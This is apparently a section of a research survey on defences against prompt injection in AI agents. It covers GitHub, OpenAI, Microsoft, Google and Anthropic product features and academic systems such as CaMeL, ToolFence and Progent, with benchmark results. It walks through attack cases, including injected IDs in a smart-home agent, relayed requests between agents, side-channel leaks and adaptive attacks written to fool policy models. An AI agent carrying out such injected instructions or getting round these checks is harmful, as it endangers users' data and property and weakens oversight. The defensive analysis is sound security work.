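Google, OpenAI, GitHub, Anthropic and Microsoft have all shipped some of these defences, but none applies Kellogg's rule by default. The closest features are optional and remove either the untrusted content or the dangerous tools. Otherwise, the companies rely mainly on sandboxes, a second model that reviews the agent's actions, or asking the user. Most of the published evidence on how well these defences work concerns Anthropic's coding agent, and Anthropic produced or paid for nearly all of it.

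### Modes that take away one colour

GitHub's MCP server gives an agent tools for repositories (stored projects), issues and pull requests by default, according to GitHub's documentation. These tools are enough for the attack Willison used to illustrate the lethal trifecta, where a stranger uses a bug report to get the agent to publish private code. Two optional modes each remove a different part of the trifecta.

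Read-only mode, which GitHub recommends for "safe exploration", removes the tools that change anything. An injection in a bug report could still mislead the agent, but could no longer make it publish private code through this server. The agent could still leak the code through another server in the same session, such as one that sends email.

Lockdown mode, which GitHub (2025) announced in December 2025, removes most of the untrusted text. On public repositories, the agent receives content only from people with push access (permission to change the project's code). If anyone else wrote an issue, the tool for reading it returns an error. Trust depends on GitHub's own permission records, so an attacker can't gain it by writing persuasive text. But the records show only who posted the text. If a trusted collaborator pasted a customer's bug report into an issue, the customer's text would reach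 the agent.

In either mode, an agent that uses only this server comes close to following Kellogg's rule. Read-only mode leaves it with red tools but no blue ones, while lockdown mode leaves it with blue tools but little red content. Whoever configures the server can turn off either mode. About 17% of users had read-only mode on in March 2026, according to the Model Context Protocol maintainers, though this doesn't show how many attacks the mode prevents. According to AI Engineer's (2026) summary of a talk by Sam Morrow of GitHub, he gave roughly the same figure, and most people never edited the few lines of settings needed to customise the server.

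GitHub also hides some tools automatically. If the user logs in with a classic access token, the server leaves out any tool the token has no permission for (GitHub, 2026). With the newer fine-grained tokens, the server offers the agent every tool, and GitHub refuses the calls that the token doesn't permit. In both cases, the protection depends on the user choosing a token with narrow permissions.

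OpenAI's Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT has a similar name but works more like GitHub's read-only mode. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026), it is for people at higher risk, such as executives and security teams, and most users don't need it. OpenAI launched it on enterprise, education and healthcare plans in February 2026 and began extending it to personal accounts in June. It limits or turns off live web access, Agent Mode, Deep Research, live connections to other services, file downloads and images in responses. Images are presumably included because an image's web address can carry data to an attacker, as in the attack on ChatGPT's Mac app.

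In Lockdown Mode, ChatGPT can still browse, but it reads only stored copies of pages, so no live request leaves OpenAI's network. This should stop an attacker from making the agent spell out a secret by visiting one public page per letter, because the attacker's server would never receive the visits. The stored pages can still contain injections, so Lockdown Mode protects the user's data much better than the accuracy of ChatGPT's answers.

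Personal users turn the mode on themselves, while workplace administrators assign it to staff. Some staff can't work without certain apps, so administrators can also permit specific apps and specific actions within them. If an administrator permits an app to send email, the agent has a blue tool again and can still read red content. OpenAI's announcement includes no measurements of how well the mode works.

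OpenAI introduced "Elevated Risk" labels at the same time, and these only inform the user. One appears with an explanation of the risks beside the setting that gives Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, internet access, but the user can still turn the setting on. OpenAI chooses which features carry the label and plans to remove it from a feature once other safeguards have reduced the risk enough. Kellogg's colours describe what a tool does, so web search would stay red even if other safeguards improved.

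### FIDES in Microsoft's agent software

Microsoft has released the most complete label system of the five companies. In May 2026 it announced the system, FIDES, as an experimental part of Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents (*Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent*, 2026). FIDES works only in Python so far, and developers have to add it to each agent themselves.

The developer labels the data each tool returns as trusted or untrusted, and as public, private or "user identity", the most sensitive level. A tool can give each item in a result its own label. The developer also sets limits on tools that take actions. One setting blocks a tool once the agent has read anything untrusted, and another blocks it once the agent has read anything more sensitive than a chosen level.

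Microsoft's example is an agent that sorts bug reports. An attacker submits a report with instructions to read a file of secret keys and post the contents as a public comment. The agent can read the report, which makes the session untrusted, and can then read the file, which makes the session private. FIDES blocks the comment because the commenting tool accepts only public data. FIDES would also block an attempt to overwrite a file, because the file-writing tool cannot run in an untrusted session.

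By default, the user can't override a block. The developer can let the user decide instead, in which case FIDES shows the tool's name and the label that caused the problem. FIDES also has a trial setting that tracks labels without blocking anything, so a company can find out how much work the rules would interrupt before enforcing them.

Microsoft's documents give different defaults for tools that a developer forgets to label. FIDES treats the output of such a tool as trusted and public according to the launch post, but as untrusted and public according to Microsoft's undated documentation.

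| Forgotten label | Default in the launch post | Default in the documentation |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages are untrusted | An injection could trigger protected tools | FIDES blocks protected tools |
| Salary records are private | The agent could publish them | The agent could publish them |

In the launch post, Microsoft asked developers whether it should adopt a stricter default, so the documentation probably describes a later version. Microsoft says that under this default a tool the developer forgot to label "fails closed rather than open", but this is true only of integrity, because both versions of FIDES treat unlabelled private data as public.

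The documentation also describes a fallback in which an unlabelled result takes the combined label of the tool's inputs. If FIDES applied this to a web search with a trusted query, it would label a stranger's page as trusted. Tools can also lack a stated limit, like the file-reading tool in Microsoft's example, which still runs after the agent has read the hostile report. A payment tool without a limit would presumably run too. Developers should label every tool explicitly and test what their installed version does without a label.

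Microsoft and GitHub are also testing labels in products that people use directly. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes an experimental setting in which GitHub's MCP server labels content from public repositories as public and untrusted, and content from private ones as private and trusted. GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent, can use these labels to block public posts after it has read both kinds of content. It can work without interruption if it uses only public or only private repositories. The scheme would label text in a private repository as trusted even if somebody had copied it from an outsider. So far, the protection covers only some of the GitHub server's tools and no other MCP servers.

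The published test results for FIDES come from the research version, which Costa and colleagues tested on AgentDojo. Microsoft's launch post and documentation contain no test results for the released product.

### Chrome's limits on websites

Browser agents are hard to colour because a single page can be both red and blue. A shop's product page may have reviews written by strangers next to a button that spends money. Google instead limits which sites the agent can use for each task.

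*Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a design with two lists of origins, which are roughly websites. The agent can only read pages from read-only origins, but it can read, click and type on pages from read-writable ones. When the agent proposes a new site, a gating function decides whether the site is relevant to the user's request. This function never receives web content, so an injection can't reach it directly. If a page contains a frame from an unlisted site, such as an advert, Chrome doesn't show that frame to the model.

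Suppose a user asks the agent to put the ingredients of an online recipe into a grocery basket. The recipe site would be read-only and the grocer read-writable. An injection in the recipe should not be able to make the agent open the user's email, because email has nothing to do with the task. But it could make the agent add forty bottles of wine to the basket, because the task requires information to pass from the recipe to the grocer. Kellogg's session rule would prevent this by blocking the agent from changing the basket after reading the recipe, but it would also make the task impossible.

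Chrome has two other checks that might catch the wine. A second model, the User Alignment Critic, compares each proposed action with the user's goal and can reject it. Like the gating function, it receives no web content, only a description of the action. The agent is also meant to stop before making a purchase or sending a message so the user can approve or complete the step. Chrome asks the user before the agent signs in with a saved password or opens a site on a fixed list of sensitive sites, such as banks.

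Google's first version tracked only the read-writable list. In August, Berschadski (2026) wrote in *Future Mode Part 2* that Chrome limits the agent to relevant sites, but did not mention separate lists for reading and acting, so these may still be only planned. Google tests Chrome against automatically generated malicious sites and offers up to $20,000 to researchers who break its limits, but neither post gives an attack success rate.

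### Approvals and sandboxes in coding agents

Codex uses MCP's annotations to determine when to request approval. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, a tool marked as destructive always requires approval, even if its author has also marked it as read-only. Codex can also request approval for tools marked as having other side effects. A malicious author could leave out these warnings.

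Codex users can approve each action, let a reviewer model decide, or turn approval prompts off. In each case, a sandbox limits what commands can do unless the user removes the sandbox. On the user's own computer, commands have no network access by default and can change files only in the project folder and temporary folders. Codex's cloud version has a setup phase that can use the network and secret keys, and it removes the keys before the agent starts work. The agent has no internet access unless the user enables it.

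Anthropic's documentation describes several permission modes for Claude Code. In Manual mode, it asks the user before most edits, shell commands and network requests. In auto mode, now the default for interactive sessions, a classifier reviews actions instead. The `bypassPermissions` mode skips almost all checks. A company or user can also write rules that forbid particular tools, and these apply in every mode.

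According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the results of those calls or the agent's explanations. Text on an attacker's web page therefore can't reach the classifier directly, and a misled agent's explanations can't influence its decision. But the classifier often can't determine where a value came from. If the agent tries to cancel job "abc123", the classifier can't distinguish a name the agent found in a list from one it made up. A system that tracked labels would record the source.

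In a test on 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff, the classifier blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. When it blocks an action, Claude looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Users can also override a block by changing modes or running the command themselves.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is useful evidence, but a model graded the harm, and users chose their own modes and may have used them for different tasks.

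The best available figures for Codex come from a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, the same one in which no injection succeeded against Claude models in auto mode. With full access, 19.03% of the attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex. Turning on the reviewer model cut the rate to 5.83%. The rate for Claude models with no reviewer was 0.09%, so the choice of model mattered more than the approval system. OpenAI has since updated the reviewer.

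Claude Code also has a sandbox, but Anthropic's documentation says it is off by default. When it is on, shell commands can change files only in the working folder and a few other permitted places, and connecting to a new network address needs approval. Sandboxed commands can still read most files on the computer by default, including those that contain passwords. If a command fails in the sandbox, Claude can ask to run it outside, unless an administrator has forbidden this.

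The sandbox covers only shell commands. MCP servers run outside it, so the sandbox would not stop an injected agent from sending private data through an email tool. The main published evidence of its effect is an 84% drop in permission requests in Anthropic's internal use, which doesn't measure how many attacks it stopped.

### Which products keep red and blue apart?

| Feature | What has a label | Who sets it | What happens | Override | Keeps red from blue? |
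|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kellogg's rule | Tools and inputs | Developer | Blocks the combination | Someone endorses the content | Yes |
| GitHub read-only mode | Tools that write | GitHub | Removes them | Change the settings | Yes, within one server |
| GitHub lockdown mode | Authors | GitHub's permission records | Withholds outsiders' text | Change the settings | Mostly |
| ChatGPT Lockdown Mode | Features that could leak data | OpenAI and administrators | Limits or removes them | Turn it off, or an administrator permits an app | Mostly, for data theft |
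| "Elevated Risk" | Risky features | OpenAI | Warns | Use the feature anyway | No |
| FIDES in Agent Framework | Results and tools | Developer | Blocks or asks | Only if the developer allows it | Yes, if the labels are right |
| Chrome | Websites | Gating function | Blocks irrelevant sites and asks about sensitive steps | User approves sensitive steps | No |
| Codex approvals | Tools with side effects | Tool's author | Asks | Approve, or turn prompts off | No |
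| Claude Code auto mode | Each action | Classifier | Blocks | Change modes | No |
| Coding sandboxes | Folders and network addresses | User or administrator | Blocks access | Approve, unless an administrator forbids it | Only for shell commands |

FIDES is the only one of these products that works like Kellogg's session rule, in which the agent keeps all its tools until it reads something untrusted. GitHub's two modes and ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode are closer to the fixed separation, because they remove content or tools before the agent starts. Chrome and the sandboxes also enforce limits, but within those limits an agent can still read a stranger's text and take a critical action.

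Companies have a commercial reason to leave the stricter modes off, since many people use agents to act on what the agents read. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a brief from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, suggests forbidding an agent from combining all three parts of the trifecta in higher-risk uses, but warns that restricting agents may make them less useful.

### Developers want sandboxes and enterprises want labels

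The Model Context Protocol (MCP) maintainers say that developers who build autonomous agents dislike confirmations and prefer sandboxes, while enterprises want more annotations than MCP now has.

Anthropic's usage figures for Claude Code fit the description of developers. In June 2026, nearly half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval, and many of these rules permitted almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started in the mode that bypasses permission checks.

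A sandbox suits coding agents because they do much of their work through a shell, where a single label for the whole shell is either too strict or too lax, and because the developer can usually undo bad edits with version control. Once the sandbox is set up, the agent can work for hours without asking about each command. But the developer has to configure each new capability, and Anthropic calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance".

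Enterprise agents often work with email, documents and customer records, where a sandbox is much less useful. In an example from Microsoft, Alex asks an agent to reply to unanswered emails. One is from Priya and includes the quarterly sales figures. Another is from Marco, who wants them but isn't allowed to see them yet. The agent needs to read the emails and send replies, so a sandbox would have to permit both. To stop the agent from sending Marco the figures, the software needs a label that records who may see them.

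Enterprises can also trust the labels on servers they run themselves, but more labels will help only if client software uses them. According to the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), no MCP client in March 2026 let users filter tools by annotation or showed annotations in its approval requests. One maintainer, Jonathan Hefner, objected to an early proposal for new annotations because it wasn't clear what a client would do differently with them.

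Microsoft suggests uses for the existing hints. A client could always allow a read-only tool that doesn't contact the outside world, and ask the user about any destructive one. It could allow a read-only tool that does contact the outside world, such as web fetch, only if everything in the request is public. The agent could then look up a public company's address, but couldn't include a customer's name in the URL it requests. The client could also label results from open-world tools as untrusted and results from tools that require a login as private.

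## Where do these defences fail?

An injection can do harm even when every tool has the right label and the software enforces every rule. The agent may make a permitted call with the wrong recipient, pass the attacker's request to another agent, or give the user a false summary. Researchers have demonstrated several such failures, but have only recently begun testing these defences against attackers who adapt.

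### The right tool with the wrong argument

CaMeL writes its whole program before it reads anything untrusted, so an injection can't add a step. Ji and colleagues tested whether an attacker could do harm without adding one. They simulated a smart home whose agent could read messages left by guests and grant people access to the front door. The owner asked the agent to give their daughter access, using the ID in a recent message. CaMeL correctly planned to read the message and then grant access. But the attacker had added text to the message that gave a different ID. CaMeL passed this ID to the access tool, which gave the wrong person access to the house.

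Willison illustrated this flaw with Bob's address, and CaMeL's labels are meant to fix it. CaMeL records that the ID came from a message, and a policy can act on that record. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026), a benchmark of attacks that tamper with the user's task, notes that CaMeL can require arguments such as a recipient or an amount to come from trusted fields. Ji and colleagues mention no such policy when they describe the attack, but CaMeL would have refused the call if one had been in place.

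The policy would also have refused the daughter's real ID, because it came in the same message. CaMeL could have asked the owner to approve the call, but the owner would have needed to know the daughter's ID to notice a wrong one. It would be better if the messaging system recorded each sender's ID in a separate field that the sender can't edit. A policy could then trust that field but not the message body, provided the daughter had sent the message herself.

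### ToolFence's check on arguments

Li, Cao and Xiao (2026), in *ToolFence*, describe a system designed to stop an attacker from changing the arguments of a permitted call. Before the agent reads anything untrusted, a language model turns the user's request into a list of permitted actions. For each argument, the list requires one of the following:

- an exact value, taken from the user's request or a trusted record;
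- a value that appears in the output of a particular tool, or in a particular field of it;
- any value, if the argument can't affect who receives something or what the action does.

Each permission also has a limited number of uses. Suppose the user asks the agent to pay $100 to BillPay. The list would permit one payment with exactly that recipient and amount. If an injection made the agent propose paying $100 to Mallory, ToolFence would block the call because the recipient doesn't match. It would also block a second payment to BillPay. Ordinary software makes these checks, so injected text can't override them. If the agent needs an action that isn't on the list, a separate language model reviews the proposed call and can add a permission for it.

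With the model Qwen3-max on AgentDojo, ToolFence reduced attack success from 21.2% to zero, while utility without attacks fell only from 66.3% to 64.3%. CaMeL also stopped every attack, but its utility was 43.1%. ToolFence took 1.63 times as long as the undefended agent, compared with 12.95 times for CaMeL.

The argument checks account for much of the protection. On Agent Security Bench with Llama 3.3 70B, removing them from the full system raised the attack success rate from 5.1% to 24.0%. Utility under attack barely changed, going from 44.3% to 45.0%.

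ToolFence did much worse on AgentLAB, a benchmark that spreads each attack over several records the agent reads during a long task. Attacks succeeded 29.4% of the time with Qwen3-max and 38.3% with Llama, compared with 76.3% and 82.1% for undefended agents. The harmful action could look like a necessary part of the task by the time the agent proposed it, and the reviewing model sometimes granted permissions that were too broad. None of these tests used attacks adapted to ToolFence. The AgentDojo attacks came from six standard templates, and AgentLAB's designers had fixed theirs in advance.

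ToolFence would probably not have stopped the smart-lock attack either. The daughter's ID and the attacker's ID were in the same message, so both would satisfy a rule that the ID must appear in that message. ToolFence's check works best when the attacker's value comes from a different source than the correct one. If the user asks the agent to pay the account in a particular bill, ToolFence can reject an account number from an unrelated email. But if the attacker can edit the bill, the false number comes from the expected source and would pass the check.

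### Requests that pass between agents

Separating red and blue tools between agents doesn't help if one agent can get another to act for it. In the AIOS-AutoGen attack, a malicious web-search agent made a trusted smart-lock agent open the front door. Ji and colleagues found that an injection in a search result can make even a benign search agent send the same request. AIOS-AutoGen broadcasts each message to every agent, but turning off broadcasting would not be enough, because the team also demonstrated the attack on AIOS-MetaGPT, where agents send messages directly to one another.

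The natural remedy, which SEAgent uses, is to treat any message from an agent that has read untrusted content as untrusted too. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extends CaMeL to systems with several agents, where an injection stored in a database can pass from the agent that reads it to another. Treating messages this way requires software with access to all of them. If two companies' agents work together, the receiving company may have to rely on the sender's labels, much as an MCP client relies on annotations from an unfamiliar server.

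Ji and colleagues also found a gap in IsolateGPT, a system that runs each tool in its own compartment with a separate language model. A central planner divides the user's request into steps and assigns them to the compartments. If a compartment tries to use a tool that isn't in the plan, IsolateGPT flags a possible attack.

For plans with several steps, IsolateGPT creates an extra compartment for the intermediate work, whose permissions it checks in less detail. In the test, the homeowner asked the agent to read a message and then give a new guest access. Poisoned text from a document database entered the extra compartment in the first step. The compartment then opened the front door, and IsolateGPT didn't flag the action.

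IsolateGPT's developers could close this gap by checking the extra compartment like the others. A second attack is harder to prevent. When the poisoned text reached the central planner, the planner followed it and opened the door. Comparing later actions with the plan can't catch this, because the attacker has influenced the plan. CaMeL avoids this by never showing untrusted text to its planner.

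### Hostile text from the user

Most of these systems treat whatever the user sends as trusted. Narisetty and colleagues warn that every later label depends on this assumption, and cite Willison's example of a user tricked into pasting untrusted text. Suppose a user copies an invoice from a website into the chat and asks the agent to pay it. If the software labels the whole message as trusted, any injection in the invoice goes straight to the planner.

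Li, Cao and Xiao found a similar problem when they tested ToolFence on 285 unauthorised calls. The full system wrongly allowed five, all from one AgentDojo task in which the user's request gave the attacker's account as a new landlord's. The calls passed ToolFence's check because the account matched the one in the request. The team considers this an inherent limit of checking where a value came from, since such a check can't detect whether someone tricked the user into supplying it.

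Software can at least label pasted text and attachments separately from what the user types. Kellogg already colours a PDF in the user's first message red. A chat program could do the same with text from the clipboard, but people also paste their own notes, so this would taint many harmless sessions. Labelling also wouldn't help a user who reads a false account number in an email and types it in. A payment tool that accepts only payees the user has approved separately would give better protection, because it doesn't depend on how the number reached the agent.

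An agent may also have several users with different permissions. Ji and colleagues combined an owner's request to read guests' messages with a guest's instruction to open the door. The attack was practical even against a model trained to resist injection with a method called SecAlign. Only the owner has the right to open the door, so the software has to record which user made each request. SEAgent keeps each user's history separate for this reason.

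### When the harm is a misleading summary

An agent may only need to read a document to summarise it, so a tool check has no dangerous call to block. If the document misleads the agent, the user may act on a false summary. Narisetty and colleagues note that CaMeL's developers explicitly say the system is not meant to prevent this kind of harm. Progent's developers similarly left out the attacks that persuade an agent to recommend a different hotel.

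Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, propose a definition of what protection would mean here. Let *q* be the user's request, *d* the untrusted material the agent has to read, and *J*(*q*, *d*) the agent's judgement, such as a score or a ranking. An attacker adds some text, δ, that should make no difference to the right answer. The agent's judgement is secure if, for every such addition,

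*J*(*q*, *d* ⊕ δ) = *J*(*q*, *d*),

where ⊕ means that the attacker has added δ to *d*. Their example is an agent that reviews scientific papers. If an author adds a sentence claiming that leading experts admire the paper, the science is no better, so the score should not change.

By their assessment, neither CaMeL nor Progent protects the agent's judgement, and detectors protect it only partly. A detector may remove an explicit instruction to give a good score. But praise contains no instruction, so a detector that looks for instructions may well let it through.

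The definition is hard to apply because somebody has to decide which text is irrelevant. For an agent that compares products, the same enthusiastic review is useful evidence if a customer wrote it but an attack if the seller did. Researchers could measure how often an agent's verdict changes when they add a sentence known to be irrelevant, but they couldn't test every possible sentence.

Labels can still reduce the damage. Software that tracks them can show the user that a summary came from untrusted sources and stop another agent from treating it as trusted. The labels don't show whether the summary is true.

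### Leaks through errors and timing

A program can reveal private data without sending it. Suppose an agent's program contacts a website only if the user's bank balance is below £1,000. The request contains nothing private, but the website's owner can infer something about the balance from whether the request arrives. Security researchers call this a side channel.

CaMeL's developers demonstrated two side channels in their own system, according to Narisetty and colleagues. One depends on indirect links like the one between the balance and the request. In the other, the attacker causes an error that occurs only for certain private values, then observes whether the program's later actions take place. *PolicySniff* (2026) describes a strict mode in CaMeL that addresses both by also labelling actions that depend on a private condition. The developers discussed a third leak, through timing, but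 CaMeL's programming language has no clock function.

Strict labelling can miss information carried by code that doesn't run. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) identifies this kind of leak in CaMeL. In a standard example, `secret` is a private yes or no, and everything else starts as public:

```
copy = True
flag = True
if secret:
    flag = False
if flag:
    copy = False
```

| `secret` | `flag` at the end | `copy` at the end |
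|---|---|---|
| True | False, private | True, public |
| False | True, public | False, public |

If `secret` is true, the fourth line makes `flag` false, and the software labels `flag` private because the change depended on private data. The last line then doesn't run, so `copy` stays true and public. If `secret` is false, `flag` never changes and stays public. The last line then runs and makes `copy` false, but `copy` stays public because the change depended only on `flag`. In both cases `copy` ends up with the same value as `secret` but is labelled public. To prevent this, the software would have to label as private everything that either branch could have changed, even if that branch didn't run. This would block more legitimate work.

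A second leak comes from CaMeL retrying after a failure. The code that manages retries is outside the part of CaMeL that tracks labels. Whether the policy blocks an attempt can depend on private data, so each attempt can reveal one bit of information about that data.

These leaks are much harder to exploit than an ordinary injection. CaMeL's planner writes the program from the user's request, so an attacker can't insert the lines above and depends on that request happening to produce a suitable program. At one bit per run, stealing a random key of 20 lowercase letters and digits would take more than 100 runs. But some secrets are only one bit long, such as whether a company has accepted a takeover offer.

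*PolicySniff* also demonstrates a leak through the hardware. An attacker whose program shares a graphics processor with the agent's model can infer which policy the agent has loaded by timing their own program's work. This requires no injection or visible tool call, so labels on the agent's data can't prevent it.

### An adaptive attack on Progent

The study that broke twelve defences didn't include any that restrict an agent's tools. In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent with an attack designed for it. They used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, for both the agent and Progent's policies, and ran the first eight user tasks in each of three AgentDojo suites. They repeated the test three times.

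Progent's checks are ordinary software, but a language model proposes changes to the policy after reading tool results. The adaptive attack targeted this model by presenting the harmful action as a routine step that somebody had already approved. The table gives averages over the three runs.

| | No defence, standard attack | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
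| Attack success, banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Attack success, chat | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Attack success, office | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Attack success, average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| Utility under attack, average | 45.2% | 27.1% | 25.8% |

The adaptive attack did worse than the standard one. Narisetty and colleagues suggest that its softer wording, aimed at the policy model, also made the agent less likely to obey it. They didn't try the adaptive attack on an undefended agent, so the result doesn't show whether Progent was strong or the attack was weak. The attack was a single handwritten template, not an automated search like those in the twelve-defence study.

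The choice of model also limits the result. Qwen2.5-7B ignored every injection in the office tasks even without a defence, so these tasks did not test Progent's security. A stronger agent might carry out more complicated attacks, but a stronger policy model might be harder to fool. The results varied little between runs, but every run used the same tasks and attacks, so Progent could still perform differently on others. Narisetty and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. They work for LaunchSafe, which is building security tools on the same principle as Progent.

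Progent's drawbacks are clearer. Utility under attack fell from 47.5% to 20.8% in chat and from 56.3% to 28.5% in office tasks, though it stayed at 31.9% in banking. The defended agent also needed about 15 times as many model calls. The Progent paper reports little loss of utility when GPT-4o wrote the policies, so the small policy model may explain much of the difference.

### Tasks that change along the way

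Progent and CaMeL did much worse on tasks that an agent can't plan in advance. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue in *AgentDyn* that AgentDojo is too easy in this respect, because by their count only 6 of its 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan. All 60 of AgentDyn's tasks do. They involve shopping, managing GitHub projects and everyday errands, and take about seven steps on average. Each also includes a legitimate third-party instruction, such as a notice on a shop's website to log in before paying, so a defence that ignores every outside instruction will fail these tasks.

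CaMeL completed none of the tasks with any of the four models in the main comparison, and no attack succeeded. It writes its program before it knows what the website will require. Progent did slightly better:

| Model | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, Progent | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, Progent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.3% | 6.7% | 37.8% | 1.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51.7% | 25.0% | 20.6% | 1.6% |
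| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60.0% | 13.3% | 11.9% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10.0% | 3.3% | 11.9% | 0.5% |

The completion figures are for runs without attacks. AgentDyn gives an agent about 33 tools per task, compared with 20 in AgentDojo, and Li, Wen and colleagues found that Progent had trouble selecting which of them to allow. Its mistakes accumulated over a long task until it was blocking almost every useful tool. A low attack success rate is then weak evidence of a good defence, because an agent with so few usable tools can't do much for anyone, including an attacker.

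The AgentDyn team told all agents to finish their tasks without asking for confirmation, because the undefended agents often stopped to ask. This put CaMeL and Progent at a disadvantage, since both can consult the user when a rule blocks a call, and user approvals greatly raised FIDES's completion rate on the ReplanInject tasks. AgentDyn therefore measures how well the defences work without a person, which is still important for agents that run unattended.

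Li, Wen and colleagues consider safety training a more practical defence. Meta SecAlign 70B, a version of Llama trained to resist injection, completed 55.0% of the tasks, and 9.0% of attacks on it succeeded. But AgentDyn's attacks are static, and in the twelve-defence study, adaptive attacks nearly always beat the same kind of training.

*When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026) proposes SARA, a system meant to keep the agent flexible. SARA lets the agent read everything but records when a tool result seems to suggest an action. If the agent then proposes an action with real effects, SARA checks whether the user's request and the earlier authorised steps support it. For example, if a user asks the agent to find the quarterly report and send it to Alice, a search result can supply the file's name but can't add a second recipient. Attack success was at most 0.63% in the four main tests on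 AgentDojo and AgentDyn, and utility was competitive with other defences. However, SARA's checks involve judgements about meaning, so an attacker could try to manipulate them as well as the agent.

### Stronger adaptive tests

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Progent and CaMeL against an automated attacker. The attacker is a language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which reviews earlier injections and their success rates, suggests why some failed, and writes a new one. It gets six rounds for each target. It isn't told which defence is in place, and it can't see the agent's reasoning or tool calls. This makes it more realistic than the attacker in the twelve-defence study, which often had far more information and computing power.

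The table shows the results on AgentDojo's banking, chat and travel tasks. Each cell gives the figures for no defence, Progent and CaMeL, in that order.

| Model | Adaptive attack success | Tasks completed without attacks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 52.4%, 7.7%, 0.0% | 66.7%, 63.2%, 26.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 8.7%, 1.5%, 1.8% | 77.2%, 73.7%, 52.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 34.7%, 3.6%, 0.3% | 63.2%, 57.9%, 28.1% |
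| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 16.5%, 4.6%, 0.5% | 89.5%, 78.9%, 38.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.8%, 0.5%, 0.5% | 70.2%, 63.2%, 40.4% |

This is much better evidence for restricting tools than the earlier test of Progent. The same attacker raised the success rate against PIGuard, a detector, from zero to 28.0% with GPT-4o mini. Against Progent and CaMeL, the adaptive attacks beat AgentDojo's static ones by at most about two percentage points. A detector has to recognise the injection, so new wording can get past it, whereas a fixed policy allows the same calls however the injection is worded.

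All the successful attacks on CaMeL were in the travel tasks. Some attacks in those tasks try to persuade the agent to recommend a particular hotel. CaMeL isn't designed to stop these, so they may account for some or all of the successes.

Undefended agents were generally more vulnerable when the user let outside text determine what to do, for example by asking the agent to complete a to-do list on a website. Progent mostly removed this difference. With GPT-4o mini, 8.3% of attacks on such tasks succeeded, compared with 10.1% on tasks where the user named the action but left details such as the recipient to outside text. Ma and colleagues explain that Progent's policy often allows only read-only tools when the user hasn't named an action. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, however, 5 of 24 attacks (20.8%) succeeded on tasks where outside text determined the action, compared with less than 4% on other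 tasks. Twenty-four cases are too few to tell whether this is a real weakness.

Ma and colleagues also ran their attacker on AgentDyn, but left out CaMeL because it would have needed many new policies. With GPT-4o mini, Progent completed only 5% of the everyday errands when there were no attacks, yet 28.5% of the adaptive attacks on these tasks succeeded. Static attacks succeeded slightly more often, at 31.0%. Progent's policies blocked most of the user's work but still allowed many of the attacker's actions.

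A more determined attacker could probably do better than these results suggest. Progent used a cheaper policy model during the search for injections than in the final test, so the attacker developed them against a slightly different version of the defence. The search was also short, at six rounds. In a test against PIGuard, doubling the number of rounds to twelve raised attack success from 28.0% to 30.8%.

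Agents that work through a shell remain a problem. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark from October, tested Progent and a simplified version of CaMeL on shell commands, using five models and 200 attack cases for each defence. Neither measurably improved security. The simplified version fixed the policy from the user's request, as CaMeL does, but left out CaMeL's interpreter and separate reading model. The result shows that these policies are hard to apply to a shell, but it doesn't show that the full CaMeL would fail there.

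Researchers can also test the rules by assuming that the attacker already controls the model and checking which harmful calls still get through, as Flowsh's developers did. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) also includes a compromised model among its attackers. This kind of test doesn't require a persuasive injection, and it prevents the model's own resistance from making a weak policy look safe.
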